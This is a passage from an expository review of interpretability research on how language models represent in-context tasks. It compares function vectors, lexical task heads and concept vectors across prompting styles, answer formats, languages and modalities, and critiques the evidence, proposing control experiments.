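Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested the separation by suppressing heads. They multiplied the output of every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by its own number between 0 and 1. Without changing the model's weights, they trained these numbers to preserve performance with one prompting style and destroy it with the other:

*loss = loss on the style to keep − loss on the style to forget*

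They trained on five of Todd and colleagues' main tasks and tested on the sixth, so the numbers could not be tailored to the test task. Accuracy fell sharply with the prompting style they tried to suppress. It often stayed high with the style they tried to keep, but not always. For plurals, suppressing instructions lowered accuracy with demonstrations from 98% to 92%, while suppressing demonstrations lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

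Instructions still worked on three of the six tasks after the heads used for demonstrations were disabled, and demonstrations still worked on four after the heads used for instructions were disabled. The antonym task was in neither group, so the two prompting styles may rely on some of the same heads for that task, although those heads might produce the antonym rather than represent the task.

The training could also rely on differences between the prompts that are unrelated to the task. A prompt with ten pairs is longer and more repetitive than an instruction, and disabling the heads that process this layout would be enough to make the model fail. So the experiment shows that researchers can often disable one route to the answer without disabling the other, but both routes could still lead to the same state.

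Nam and colleagues give another reason to interpret low overlap cautiously. They searched the same model ten times for the heads it needs to answer questions about syntax, changing only the random seed. About 73% of the heads were important in at least one run, but only 0.7% were important in all ten. A model can evidently do a task with any of several combinations of heads. Davidson and colleagues' scores do not come from this kind of search, but two different lists of heads may still serve the same function.

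### Heads that write words for the task

Yang and colleagues first looked at what attention heads write, then at their effects. They studied 17 simple tasks in 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

For each task, they listed words that describe it. The antonym list has eight entries: "reverse", "opposing", "opposite", variants of these, and a Chinese character with a similar meaning. They decoded each head's output at the last token with the logit lens. They counted a head as a *lexical task head* for a prompting style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its top ten words was on the list. These thresholds are arbitrary, but random words would almost never meet them. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so ten random tokens would include a word from the antonym list less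 than 0.1% of the time.

The researchers applied this criterion separately to instructions and demonstrations, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. For example, one head in layer 13 decoded to "opposite" and "reverse" for both "The antonym of push is" and "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:".

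Heads shared by instructions and demonstrations could still produce different outputs for each, so Yang and colleagues patched those outputs. They averaged them over prompts in one style, multiplied the averages by a constant, and used the results to replace the same heads' outputs in a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects on accuracy. As a control, they used averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency when the target task was naming its capital. These averages were much less effective, even though related tasks use many of the same heads.

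Patching recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. On the tasks where it recovered least, the model must depend heavily on something else. Yang and colleagues accept that lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism and that function vectors may be another part.

They found a similar result for tasks that combine two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. They identified heads for "country" and "capital city" separately, and activating both recovered 12–50% of performance.

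The results of these experiments depend on the multiplier. When the researchers prompted the model for JavaScript code and strengthened heads that write "Python", the smallest multiplier left the output in JavaScript. A moderate one made the model produce Python 90% of the time, and a large one made it repeat the word "Python". In the paper's example for the moderate multiplier, the Python code appears as comments inside the JavaScript function. The heads clearly influence which language the model writes, but their effect at several times their normal strength may differ from their usual role.

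Base models also have lexical task heads. For most tasks, they had fewer than instruction-trained models did, but these were largely the same heads and had comparable effects. Post-training may therefore strengthen an existing shared mechanism, in addition to making the changes that Davidson and colleagues observed.

### Why some prompts fail

Yang and colleagues argue that prompting is unreliable because some prompts activate the lexical task heads too weakly. Successful prompts activated more of these heads, and did so more strongly. Adding demonstrations tended to have the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads, the strength of their activation, or both rose with accuracy.

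These are correlations, and a longer prompt changes many things besides these heads. To test causation, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified averages from successful ones. This corrected some of the answers.

Yang and colleagues also identified *retrieval heads* later in the model. The outputs of these heads decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". When the lexical task heads were strengthened, more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score. We would expect this if the lexical task heads specify the task and the retrieval heads look up the answer.

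The repair test used only prompts that the model had failed, so accuracy started at zero and could only rise. Judging how useful the repair is also requires knowing how many correct answers the same intervention makes wrong. If a strong activation from another task corrected nearly as many failures, they might be due more to the model giving several answers similar probabilities than to a weak task state.

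### When one demonstration fits another task

A prompt can also fail because it activates the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", intending it to name the producer. Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so the second pair fits that task but also suggests naming a product's country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge".

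To test this explanation, the researchers put the Hwasong-6 pair into prompts about many different products. They compared these with prompts that had the same queries and number of pairs, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer of the heads for "company", and activated them less strongly, but activated the heads for "country" more strongly. This mixture would be unsurprising if the state is close to a sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations, as *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports for function vectors.

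"America" is a real mistake here, because "Siri: Apple" does not fit the country task. In the paper's second example, the model saw demonstrations such as [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, where the rule is to choose the even number. It followed this rule 94% of the time. When the second demonstration was [4, 3] → 4 instead, "choose the first number" fitted equally well. The model then never chose the even number on the test lists, but these answers were wrong only relative to the rule the researchers had in mind.

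The heads for the even-number task decoded mainly to words like "pair" and "two". These words could describe evenness or reflect the fact that every list has two numbers. Both ambiguity experiments measured the competing heads without suppressing them. If suppressing the "country" heads in the Hwasong-6 prompt changed the output from "America" to "Dodge", we would have much better evidence that competition caused the error.

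### Do the two results conflict?

Davidson and colleagues conclude that different prompting styles do not produce a common task representation "through function vectors". Yang and colleagues conclude that the styles do share a task representation, but of another kind. The difference begins with how each group selected attention heads.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
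| How a head qualifies | It makes the right answer more probable | It writes words that describe the task |
| Heads selected | The same 20 for every task, separately for each style | A separate set for each task and style, of any size |
| Overlap between styles | 4–7 heads out of 20 | 73% on average |
| Main intervention | Adding the summed outputs at one layer | Replacing the heads' own outputs, at adjustable strength |

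Both results can be true because they describe mostly different heads. Yang and colleagues found that the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were largely separate from the lexical task heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a similar separation between heads selected for their effects and heads selected because they respond alike across formats.

Some heads can cause the right answer under both styles but do not appear on both of Davidson and colleagues' lists. One reason could be that the lists average over about 50 tasks, so a head that matters a great deal for antonyms but not for the other tasks would get a low average score. Another could be that Davidson and colleagues patched one head at a time, at normal strength, while Yang and colleagues patched a whole group and amplified it. A group can have a large effect even if each head's effect is small.

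The comparison is therefore evidence against a single state that holds all of the model's information about the task. There could still be a shared part alongside parts specific to instructions or demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues say that their methods did not find a common representation, but that they cannot prove none exists.

### Does the word list build in agreement?

Yang and colleagues used the same list of words for both styles, so any head that qualified under both had to write similar words under both. The overlap in location was not guaranteed in this way, because one set of heads could have written "opposite" after instructions and another set after demonstrations, leaving almost no overlap.

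The comparison with unrelated tasks suggests that heads don't generally write the same words whatever the task is, though some might. Translation, for instance, used a mostly different set of heads from tasks about facts. Individual heads also changed their output with the task. For example, the layer-13 head that wrote "opposite" for antonyms wrote "multiple" for plurals.

A head might also respond to the query alone, for example by writing "cities" whenever the query is a country. The related-task control tests this with prompts about currencies, which contain the same countries. If the query were responsible, activations from those prompts should have helped the model name capitals just as much.

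To check their choice of words, Yang and colleagues had three commercial language models write new lists. With these, they found similar numbers of heads in similar layers, which suggests that the result does not depend on the researchers' own vocabulary. The built-in agreement remains, however, because the new lists also consist of words for the task. Testing lists of equally common but unrelated words would show how often heads qualify under both styles for other reasons.

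For most of the 17 tasks, the listed words mainly name the kind of answer, such as "city" for capitals, "company" for producers and "French" for translation into French. A head that writes "city" may represent only "answer with a city", and the model's knowledge of Japan could then supply "Tokyo". The currency control cannot exclude this, because a currency is a different kind of answer from a capital. A task that asks for a city other than the capital would be a better control.

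Antonyms are more informative because "opposite" describes how the output relates to the input, and the answer could be almost any word. Synonyms would again be a good control. If antonym averages from instructions and from demonstrations each made the model answer "dirty" to a bare "clean:", and equally strong synonym averages did not, the shared heads would carry more than the type of answer. Researchers could then replace those heads' outputs with synonym averages in normal antonym prompts. If the heads hold a common state that the model relies on, it should no longer answer "dirty" to either "Give the opposite of: clean" or "hot: cold; big: small; clean:".

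## Changing the answer format and the language

The instructions and demonstrations compared so far had the same correct answer, the English word "dirty". A prompt can also ask for the opposite of "clean" as a multiple-choice question, where the correct answer is a letter, or in French, where the opposite of "propre" is "sale". If a model has a state that represents the antonym task itself, that state should appear in all three cases.

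### Crossing tasks with formats

Suppose a researcher compares open-ended antonym prompts with multiple-choice plural prompts and finds that the model's states separate into two groups. The groups could reflect the tasks or the formats. A *crossed design* avoids this problem by presenting every task in every format. The researcher can then check whether the state for an open-ended antonym prompt is closer to the state for a multiple-choice antonym prompt or to the state for an open-ended plural prompt.

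*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from cognitive neuroscience, turns this comparison into a number. The researcher records one attention head's output at the last token of each prompt and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. The head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal table, which has a 1 for pairs of prompts that share a task and a 0 for all other pairs.

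Four prompts make six pairs. The table gives invented similarities for two heads, then the ideal values for a head that responds only to the task and for one that responds only to the format.

| Pair of prompts | Head A | Head B | Ideal for task | Ideal for format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
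| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

From the top row down, head A's similarities have the ranks 6, 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2, where 1 is the lowest. In the ideal table for task, the two ones share the rank 5.5 and the four zeros share 2.5. If r and s are the two sets of ranks, both with a mean of 3.5, the correlation is

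*ρ = Σ(r − 3.5)(s − 3.5) / √(Σ(r − 3.5)² · Σ(s − 3.5)²) = 12 / √(17.5 · 12) ≈ 0.83*

This is the highest possible score here, because the ideal table has ties and the head's similarities do not. Head A scores 0 against the ideal table for format. The scores for Head B are reversed, at 0 for task and 0.83 for format. The score depends only on the order of the similarities, so a head can score well even if its outputs for the two antonym prompts are not especially alike, as long as its outputs for different tasks are less alike.

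A researcher can make an ideal table for any property of the prompts. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) used separate tables for the relation, the language, the type of response and other properties. As with a probe, a high score does not show that the model uses the information.

### Seven relations in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson applied this method to seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects ("rain" to "wet"), translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French prompts and English multiple-choice prompts. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, 1,050 in all, on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

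They ranked the heads in two ways. The first ranking used Todd and colleagues' indirect effects, averaged over all the formats, and its top heads supplied the function vectors. The second used each head's similarity score for the relation. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the top heads in the second ranking.

The function vectors grouped mainly by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, those from prompts of the same format type had an average similarity of 0.90, although most of these pairs involved different relations. Function vectors for the same relation had a similarity close to zero when one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice one. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format type.

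The two rankings also had mostly different heads at the top. Their top 20s shared no heads in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. The lists overlapped more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top 100s shared 28 heads, while two random lists of 100 would share about 10. Both kinds of head were most common in similar layers.

The similarity score is a slightly loose measure of consistency across formats. About a third of the pairs with the same relation also have the same format, so a head can get part of its score without being consistent across formats. The score is also higher for heads that distinguish all seven relations, and could be low for a head that responds consistently only to antonyms.

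### How much a low similarity rules out

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if function vectors contained a format-independent task state, encoded linearly, it would show up as similarity between formats. But a shared part could be real and still have little effect on the similarity. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a task part of length 1, and that all the different parts are at right angles to one another. Then

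*similarity for the same format and different tasks = 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.90*

*similarity for the same task and different formats = 1² / (3² + 1²) = 0.10*

These invented vectors would look much like the real ones, with a similarity of 0.90 within a format and almost none across formats, even though the task part is identical in every format. To check whether the real vectors contain such a part, researchers could subtract each format's average over the seven relations and compare what is left across formats.

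One of the paper's own tests suggests that the formats share something, because the outputs of function-vector heads in one format can help with the task in a quite different one. The researchers averaged each head's output over correct prompts in one format and patched that average into disrupted prompts in another. When the averages came from multiple-choice prompts, patching the most effective head in Llama 3.1 70B raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by an average of 23 percentage points. The heads with the largest effects in this test were mostly function-vector heads, and none of the top five concept heads was among them.

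This is not conclusive, because the patch also removes whatever misleading output the head produced on the disrupted prompt. Averages from another relation would be a suitable control. Patching in the other direction raised the right multiple-choice answer by only 2 points at most. A multiple-choice answer also depends on comparing the options, and a single head's output from an open-ended prompt may not help with that.

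### Steering towards "sweet"

To find out what the vectors do when inserted, the researchers wrote prompts with two tasks. Each prompt had three examples of one relation, then two translations from English to French, then a query. When the first relation was antonyms and the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B continued with the translation if no vector was inserted, giving a probability of 49% to the first piece of "salé" and only 2% to "sweet".

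They then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats at the last token. The table shows the resulting changes in probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Gain for "sweet" with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet", +56 | +49 |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su", +31; "dou", +27 | +54 |
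| Multiple-choice English prompts | opening bracket, +53 | +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", both French for "sweet". If so, the French function vector carried the language as well as the antonym task. The multiple-choice function vector mostly made the model start a bracketed answer. The concept vector promoted "sweet" whichever format it came from.

The same pattern held more widely. Function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from prompts that were open-ended and in English, as the prompt being steered was. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym. The vector therefore seems to specify only the relation, with the rest of the prompt determining the language.

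These effects required strong interventions. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, depending on the model. They chose the multiplier and the number of heads using antonym prompts, so the antonym results are probably somewhat inflated. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best setting used a single head.

### Why concept vectors fail on bare prompts

Concept vectors could strengthen the antonym task in the "salty" prompt, which already contained antonym examples, but they had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. By the transfer tests described earlier, they are therefore not sufficient to produce the task. Ordinary activation patching also did not identify the concept heads as important.

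Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, which carry it out. Or the two kinds of head may work independently, with the concept heads serving as a backup if the main mechanism fails.

Removing the concept heads' information about the task could distinguish these possibilities. If the concept heads pass the task on to the function-vector heads, the outputs of the function-vector heads should change, whereas removing a backup might have little effect until the function-vector heads were disabled too. Kharlapenko and colleagues found detection features in Gemma-1 2B that pass the task on to execution features, but those detection features were active at earlier tokens, not at the last one. The model may also make no use of the concept heads' information, even as a backup, but patching heads one at a time could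 have missed their joint effect.

### What a state just before the answer must carry

The paper concludes more broadly that models form abstract representations of relations but perform in-context tasks mainly through format-specific mechanisms. The evidence supports the first claim well for these seven relations, but whether it supports the second depends on what we should expect to find at the last token.

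Just before it answers, the model must predict the next token. For the antonym of "clean", this could be the start of "dirty" or of the French "sale", or part of an option such as "(b)". Any state that directly determines this token must differ between formats, even if it was computed from a more abstract state. Format dependence at the last prompt token is therefore no evidence against a format-independent task state in a lower layer or at an earlier token.

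The researchers partly tested this explanation with multiple-choice prompts whose answers were words instead of letters. The function vectors for these prompts still grouped by format, so the type of answer token cannot fully explain the grouping. But choosing a word from a list is a different operation from producing one, and a state close to the answer might have to specify which operation to perform.

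There is also some evidence of format dependence at earlier tokens. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, adding noise at any one demonstration did almost no harm, but transplanting the states from all the demonstrations at once moved the task to another prompt 96% of the time. Transfer was 90% when the two prompts had similar output formats and 0% when they used the same operation with different output formats. The paper concludes that the model encodes templates for the output rather than the abstract identity of the task.

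That conclusion goes too far, because the states at a demonstration's output also carry the form of that output, such as its case or punctuation. Transplanting them transfers this form along with anything more abstract. If the form clashes with what the new prompt requires, the experiment would record a failure even if the states also contained a format-independent task. Li and colleagues could read the task at many earlier tokens, but they did not test whether its representation stayed the same when the answer format changed.

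### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether an earlier, format-independent state feeds the format-specific ones, researchers could switch the task in one format using states from another. They would first give the model a multiple-choice question about the opposite of "clean", with the options (a) dirty, (b) spotless, (c) wooden and (d) early. They would then:

1. average the model's states over many open-ended English antonym prompts, and separately over many open-ended English synonym prompts, at an earlier token or in a lower layer;
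2. subtract the antonym average from the synonym average, which should remove most of what the format contributes;
3. add this difference at the corresponding place in the multiple-choice prompt and in a French antonym prompt, and let the later layers run.

If the earlier state is format-independent and the model uses it, the answers should become "(b)" and a French synonym of "propre". The outputs of the function-vector heads should also change to their normal values for synonyms in each prompt's own format. If only differences taken from the prompt's own format worked, the format-specific account would be much stronger. The difference should come from plain averages so that it doesn't act through an unused pathway. A removal test would still be needed.

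### The same operation in three languages

The experiment on the opposite of "small", mentioned at the start, comes close to this test for languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same request in English, French and Chinese. They studied the model's computation with a *replacement model*, which approximates the original using 30 million features that are often easy to interpret. Their simplified diagram contains 27 multilingual features, of which 20 were active in all three languages.

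They divided the computation into an operation (antonym), a word to apply it to ("small") and an output language, and edited each separately:

- They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for the size aspect of "small" with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
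- They replaced the features that detect the prompt's language. The output language changed, but the model still gave the opposite of "small".

Features from English changed the task in French and Chinese without changing the language, which is much better evidence for a shared task state than overlapping features alone. The antonym features were active in the middle layers at the last token, so even a state near the answer can contain a language-independent part alongside information about the language.

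However, the interventions were unnaturally strong. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the switch took effect only at about four times the normal level, although this threshold was similar in all three languages. They also describe their case studies as a biased sample, because the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Only ten of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the detailed diagrams for all three prompts. Every prompt called for a single word, so the experiment does not test letters and brackets.

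### Translation as a task with a language in it

Changing the language is less straightforward for translation, where the output language is part of the task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from prompts that translated English words into French, German or Spanish, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested the vectors on bare prompts with 120 other English words. A vector from a single language pair moved the correct translation up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "password", the tokens that gained most in Gemma-2-2B included its Italian, Spanish and Russian translations.

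They also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. Correct translations then ranked lower, both in the language that supplied the vector and in others, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most 1–2 points. This suggests that the models normally use this direction to translate.

A vector from English-to-French prompts that also promotes Russian words does not fully specify the task. It seems to represent something like "translate from English", without specifying the target language. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed their larger models towards French answers almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Gains in rank can also overstate a vector's effect because, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, a token that moves from 10,000th place to 5,000th is still far from being the answer.

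*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) separated selecting the language from preserving the meaning by disrupting them one at a time. In some prompts, the demonstrations had correct translations into various wrong languages, and in others they had unrelated sentences in the right language. Activation patching on the first kind of prompt identified heads that help select the language, and patching on the second kind identified heads that help preserve the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, roughly a quarter of the heads in the top 5% for one were also in the top 5% for the other, which is more than expected by chance, but most of the heads were distinct.

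The researchers then gave the model a sentence with no instruction or examples. As it generated each token, they added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group. The translations were about as good as those the model produced from an explicit instruction. Vectors for preserving meaning taken from one language pair also worked for another, with little loss of quality. So part of the translation task is shared across languages, and the model combines it with a separate specification of the output language. Kharlapenko and colleagues found a similar division in Gemma-1 2B, where several translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed another feature for the language.

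### Labels that stay the same

Cross-language transfer is less informative when the vector could succeed simply by promoting a set of labels. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from emotion-labelling prompts in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Each vector improved Qwen3-8B's results in all five languages. On Chinese texts, the average F1 (a combination of precision and recall) across emotions rose from 18.4 to 43.5 with a Chinese vector and to 44.2 with an English one.

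The gains were larger when the researchers added colours and nations to the list of possible labels. Without a vector, the model's score on English texts was 0.6, but an English vector raised it to 48.6. A vector that meant only "answer with an emotion" might account for much of this gain, because it would rule out the colours and nations. A good control would be a vector for a different task with the same labels, such as naming an emotion that the text does *not* express.

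### Text examples and picture queries

Models that accept pictures allow a larger change of input. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, used six tasks, including naming a country's capital and naming an animal's young. They saved the model's state after five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and wrote it into a run where the query was a picture and nothing in the prompt specified the task.

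In Idefics2, the best of the three models, inserting the text vector gave the right answer 51% of the time, averaged over the tasks. Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. Putting the text examples in the prompt scored 18%, because the model often described the picture or repeated its input. Picture examples scored 43%, which was also lower than the inserted text vector. The text examples evidently produced a usable task state, but the model did not apply it to the picture unless the vector was inserted.

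Vectors from instructions worked about as well as vectors from five text examples. Vectors from Mistral, the text-only model that Idefics2's developers built it from, also worked, scoring 52%. Mistral had never processed a picture, so its task state cannot have been specific to picture queries. For the same task, vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.58 for mismatched vectors.

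Luo and colleagues plotted the states from a middle layer and found that they grouped mainly by task, whether the examples were text or pictures, although the two food tasks overlapped. For both kinds of example, the logit lens gave words such as "headquarters" for capitals and "currency" for currencies. These words mainly name the type of answer, as do the words from most lexical task heads.

These results look very different from the near-orthogonal function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but the experiments changed different things. Luo and colleagues changed how the model received the examples and the query, while the answer was always a word or short phrase. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) also mainly varied the presentation, crossing five relations with symbolic, wordy and question-and-answer prompts. It found that projecting the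 states onto a learned subspace removed much of the variation due to format and brought states for the same task closer together. Separating the effects of presentation and answer form would require crossing both with the task, for instance by giving each question in text and picture versions and asking for a word in half of the prompts for each version and a letter in the other half.

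## Checking whether one vector carries a rule

A vector taken from antonym prompts could make a model answer "dirty" to a bare "clean:" in two ways. It might encode the rule "give the opposite", or it might act like a single stored example, as if the prompt were "hot: cold; clean:". The model has already learned many pairs of opposites, so one example could be enough to make it give the opposite of "clean".

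Antonyms are therefore a poor test of which account is right. The two accounts make different predictions about tasks that one example cannot specify. Suppose the task is to swap the case of a letter: "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". A vector that held this rule should work for both lowercase and uppercase letters. A vector that acted like the example "a: A" should capitalize lowercase letters but give the model no guidance for "B".

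### A blend of the demonstrations

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) defend the single-example account in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They conjecture that a task vector is a weighted sum of the model's states for the demonstrations, and that the model treats this sum as one demonstration. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they renamed the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". The abstract now describes the vector as a demonstration distilled from the originals, which is less specific about how the model combines them.

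The argument begins with linear transformers, simplified models whose attention heads use their scores directly, without a softmax. Each prompt sets a new regression problem. A hidden matrix W turns every input vector x into an output y = Wx, and the model must use the examples to predict the output for a new input. Dong and colleagues wrote each example as an input token, a blank token that stands for an arrow, and an output token.

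They then looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient of the training error is zero. At the critical points they found, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of all the pairs at every arrow. Later layers use the joined pairs to improve an estimate of W step by step. These layers can treat the sum at an arrow as another example because it has the same form as a joined pair.

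This analysis assumes a particular structure for the weight matrices, and training may not reach the critical point it identifies. However, the weights of small models that Dong and colleagues trained closely matched the predicted pattern. The sums at the arrows didn't make these models better at regression, since models trained without arrows did equally well. According to the theory, the sums become useful if training randomly drops tokens, because a sum preserves information from examples that the model has lost.

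The theory also predicts that later demonstrations get more weight when there is random dropping and attention only looks backwards. When Dong and colleagues perturbed the demonstrations in a language model's prompt one at a time, the changes in its task vector closely followed this trend. But *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that the model also gives more weight to clear examples than to ambiguous ones, so the weights can't depend on position alone.

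### Why one pair has rank one

In the simplest linear transformer, the prediction for a query x is, apart from a constant factor,

*Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)*

Each example contributes its output, weighted by how similar its input is to the query. Suppose one example of copying maps (1, 0) to itself and another maps (0, 1) to itself. For the query (1, 0), the first example contributes (1, 0) and the second contributes nothing, so the model copies correctly. It also copies (0, 1) correctly.

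Now average the two examples. This gives a single pair with input u = (½, ½) and output v = (½, ½), and the prediction becomes

*v (u · x)*

For (1, 0) this is ½ · (½, ½) = (¼, ¼), and for (0, 1) it is also (¼, ¼), so the two queries now give the same output. Other choices of u and v don't help, because v(u · x) is always a multiple of v (a rank-one map), while copying both queries requires outputs in two different directions (a rank-two map).

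Dong and colleagues used this limit to predict where task vectors should fail. They built two-way tasks, which they called bijection tasks, by mixing a mapping with its reverse in the same prompt, as in "a → A, B → b". They proved that a rank-one map can send x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. Both outputs are multiples of v, so y must equal c · x for some number c. Applying the map twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. They therefore expected task vectors to fail on two-way tasks except copying, where y = x, and antonyms, which they treated as the case y = −x.

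### The prediction in a language model

The test used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. The table gives accuracy with demonstrations and with a task vector, for each direction alone and then for the two-way task.

| Task | Forward: demonstrations | Forward: vector | Reverse: demonstrations | Reverse: vector | Two-way: demonstrations | Two-way: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letter to capital | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
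| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 89% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 100% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Verb to past tense | 98% | 91% | 99% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 94% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The vectors preserved most of the accuracy in each direction alone but much less when the prompt mixed the two directions. In the letter task, the vector could make the model produce the right letter but not the right case. The past-tense result is less informative because the model did poorly on the two-way version even with demonstrations.

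The rank-one argument doesn't explain the successes, though. The vector copied letters with 98% accuracy, but a rank-one map cannot copy even two letters that point in different directions, as the two-dimensional example shows. The proof allows y = x for only one pair at a time. A rank-one map cannot capitalise a whole alphabet either. It could reverse "hot" and "cold", but it couldn't also reverse "big" and "small" if that pair pointed in another direction. Words with opposite meanings probably don't have opposite vectors anyway, since words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar representations.

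The real model must therefore contribute much more than a linear transformer could. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that trained vectors pass through the later layers in a largely linear way, but this finding doesn't describe how the answer depends on the query.

A weaker version of the conjecture fits the results better. Llama-7B can already copy, capitalise and find opposites, so the vector may only need to point to one of these operations. A blend of "a → A" and "B → b" would then point to two operations without specifying when to use each. Antonyms would avoid this problem because "hot → cold" and "cold → hot" are examples of the same relation. If so, the antonym result is equally consistent with the vector carrying a general rule or a single example.

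### Is a vector worth one demonstration?

If a task vector works like one demonstration, a prompt with the vector but no examples should do about as well as a prompt with one real example. Dong and colleagues found this in linear transformers with four-dimensional inputs, where the true task, W, is known and a single example reveals only part of it. A vector can therefore improve the answers in a transfer test while carrying only part of the task.

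The comparison comes out differently in Llama-13B. The table gives average accuracy for five groups of tasks, with vectors from ten-demonstration prompts.

| Group of tasks | One demonstration | Three demonstrations | Bare prompt with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 69.5% | 86.2% | 68.8% |
| Algorithmic | 73.7% | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Translation | 57.8% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| Linguistic | 56.2% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
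| Two-way | 44.8% | 62.2% | 50.7% |

The vector helped about as much as one demonstration on knowledge tasks and three on linguistic tasks, so it does not behave like an ordinary example. A "representative" example might be clearer than an ordinary one, but allowing for this makes the conjecture harder to test, because an ideal example that identified the task for every query would work almost like a rule.

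Dong and colleagues also tried to overcome the limit of a single vector by inserting several. In a prompt with N demonstrations, they replaced the state at every arrow, including the one after the query, with a vector from a different ten-demonstration prompt. With four demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 84.7% with one vector to 85.6% with five. Accuracy on two-way tasks rose, as predicted, from 70.4% to 72.5%. With one demonstration, adding a second vector slightly lowered accuracy on translation and linguistic tasks. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated trials. The extra vectors also come from additional demonstrations, which could explain some of the improvement.

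All these results come from a few dozen tasks at most. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) criticise the field for relying on small benchmarks and introduce a dataset of 3,096 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each. They also conclude that a single vector is insufficient, which could be true for several reasons. A task may need a mapping that one vector cannot express, or it may consist of steps that each need their own state, as in the multi-part answers that Li and colleagues studied.

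### Replacing the vector with an operation

A fixed vector makes the same change whatever the query is. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace it with a change that depends on the query. They start from an exact identity for the output of any attention head:

*output = w · (output with the demonstrations masked) + b*

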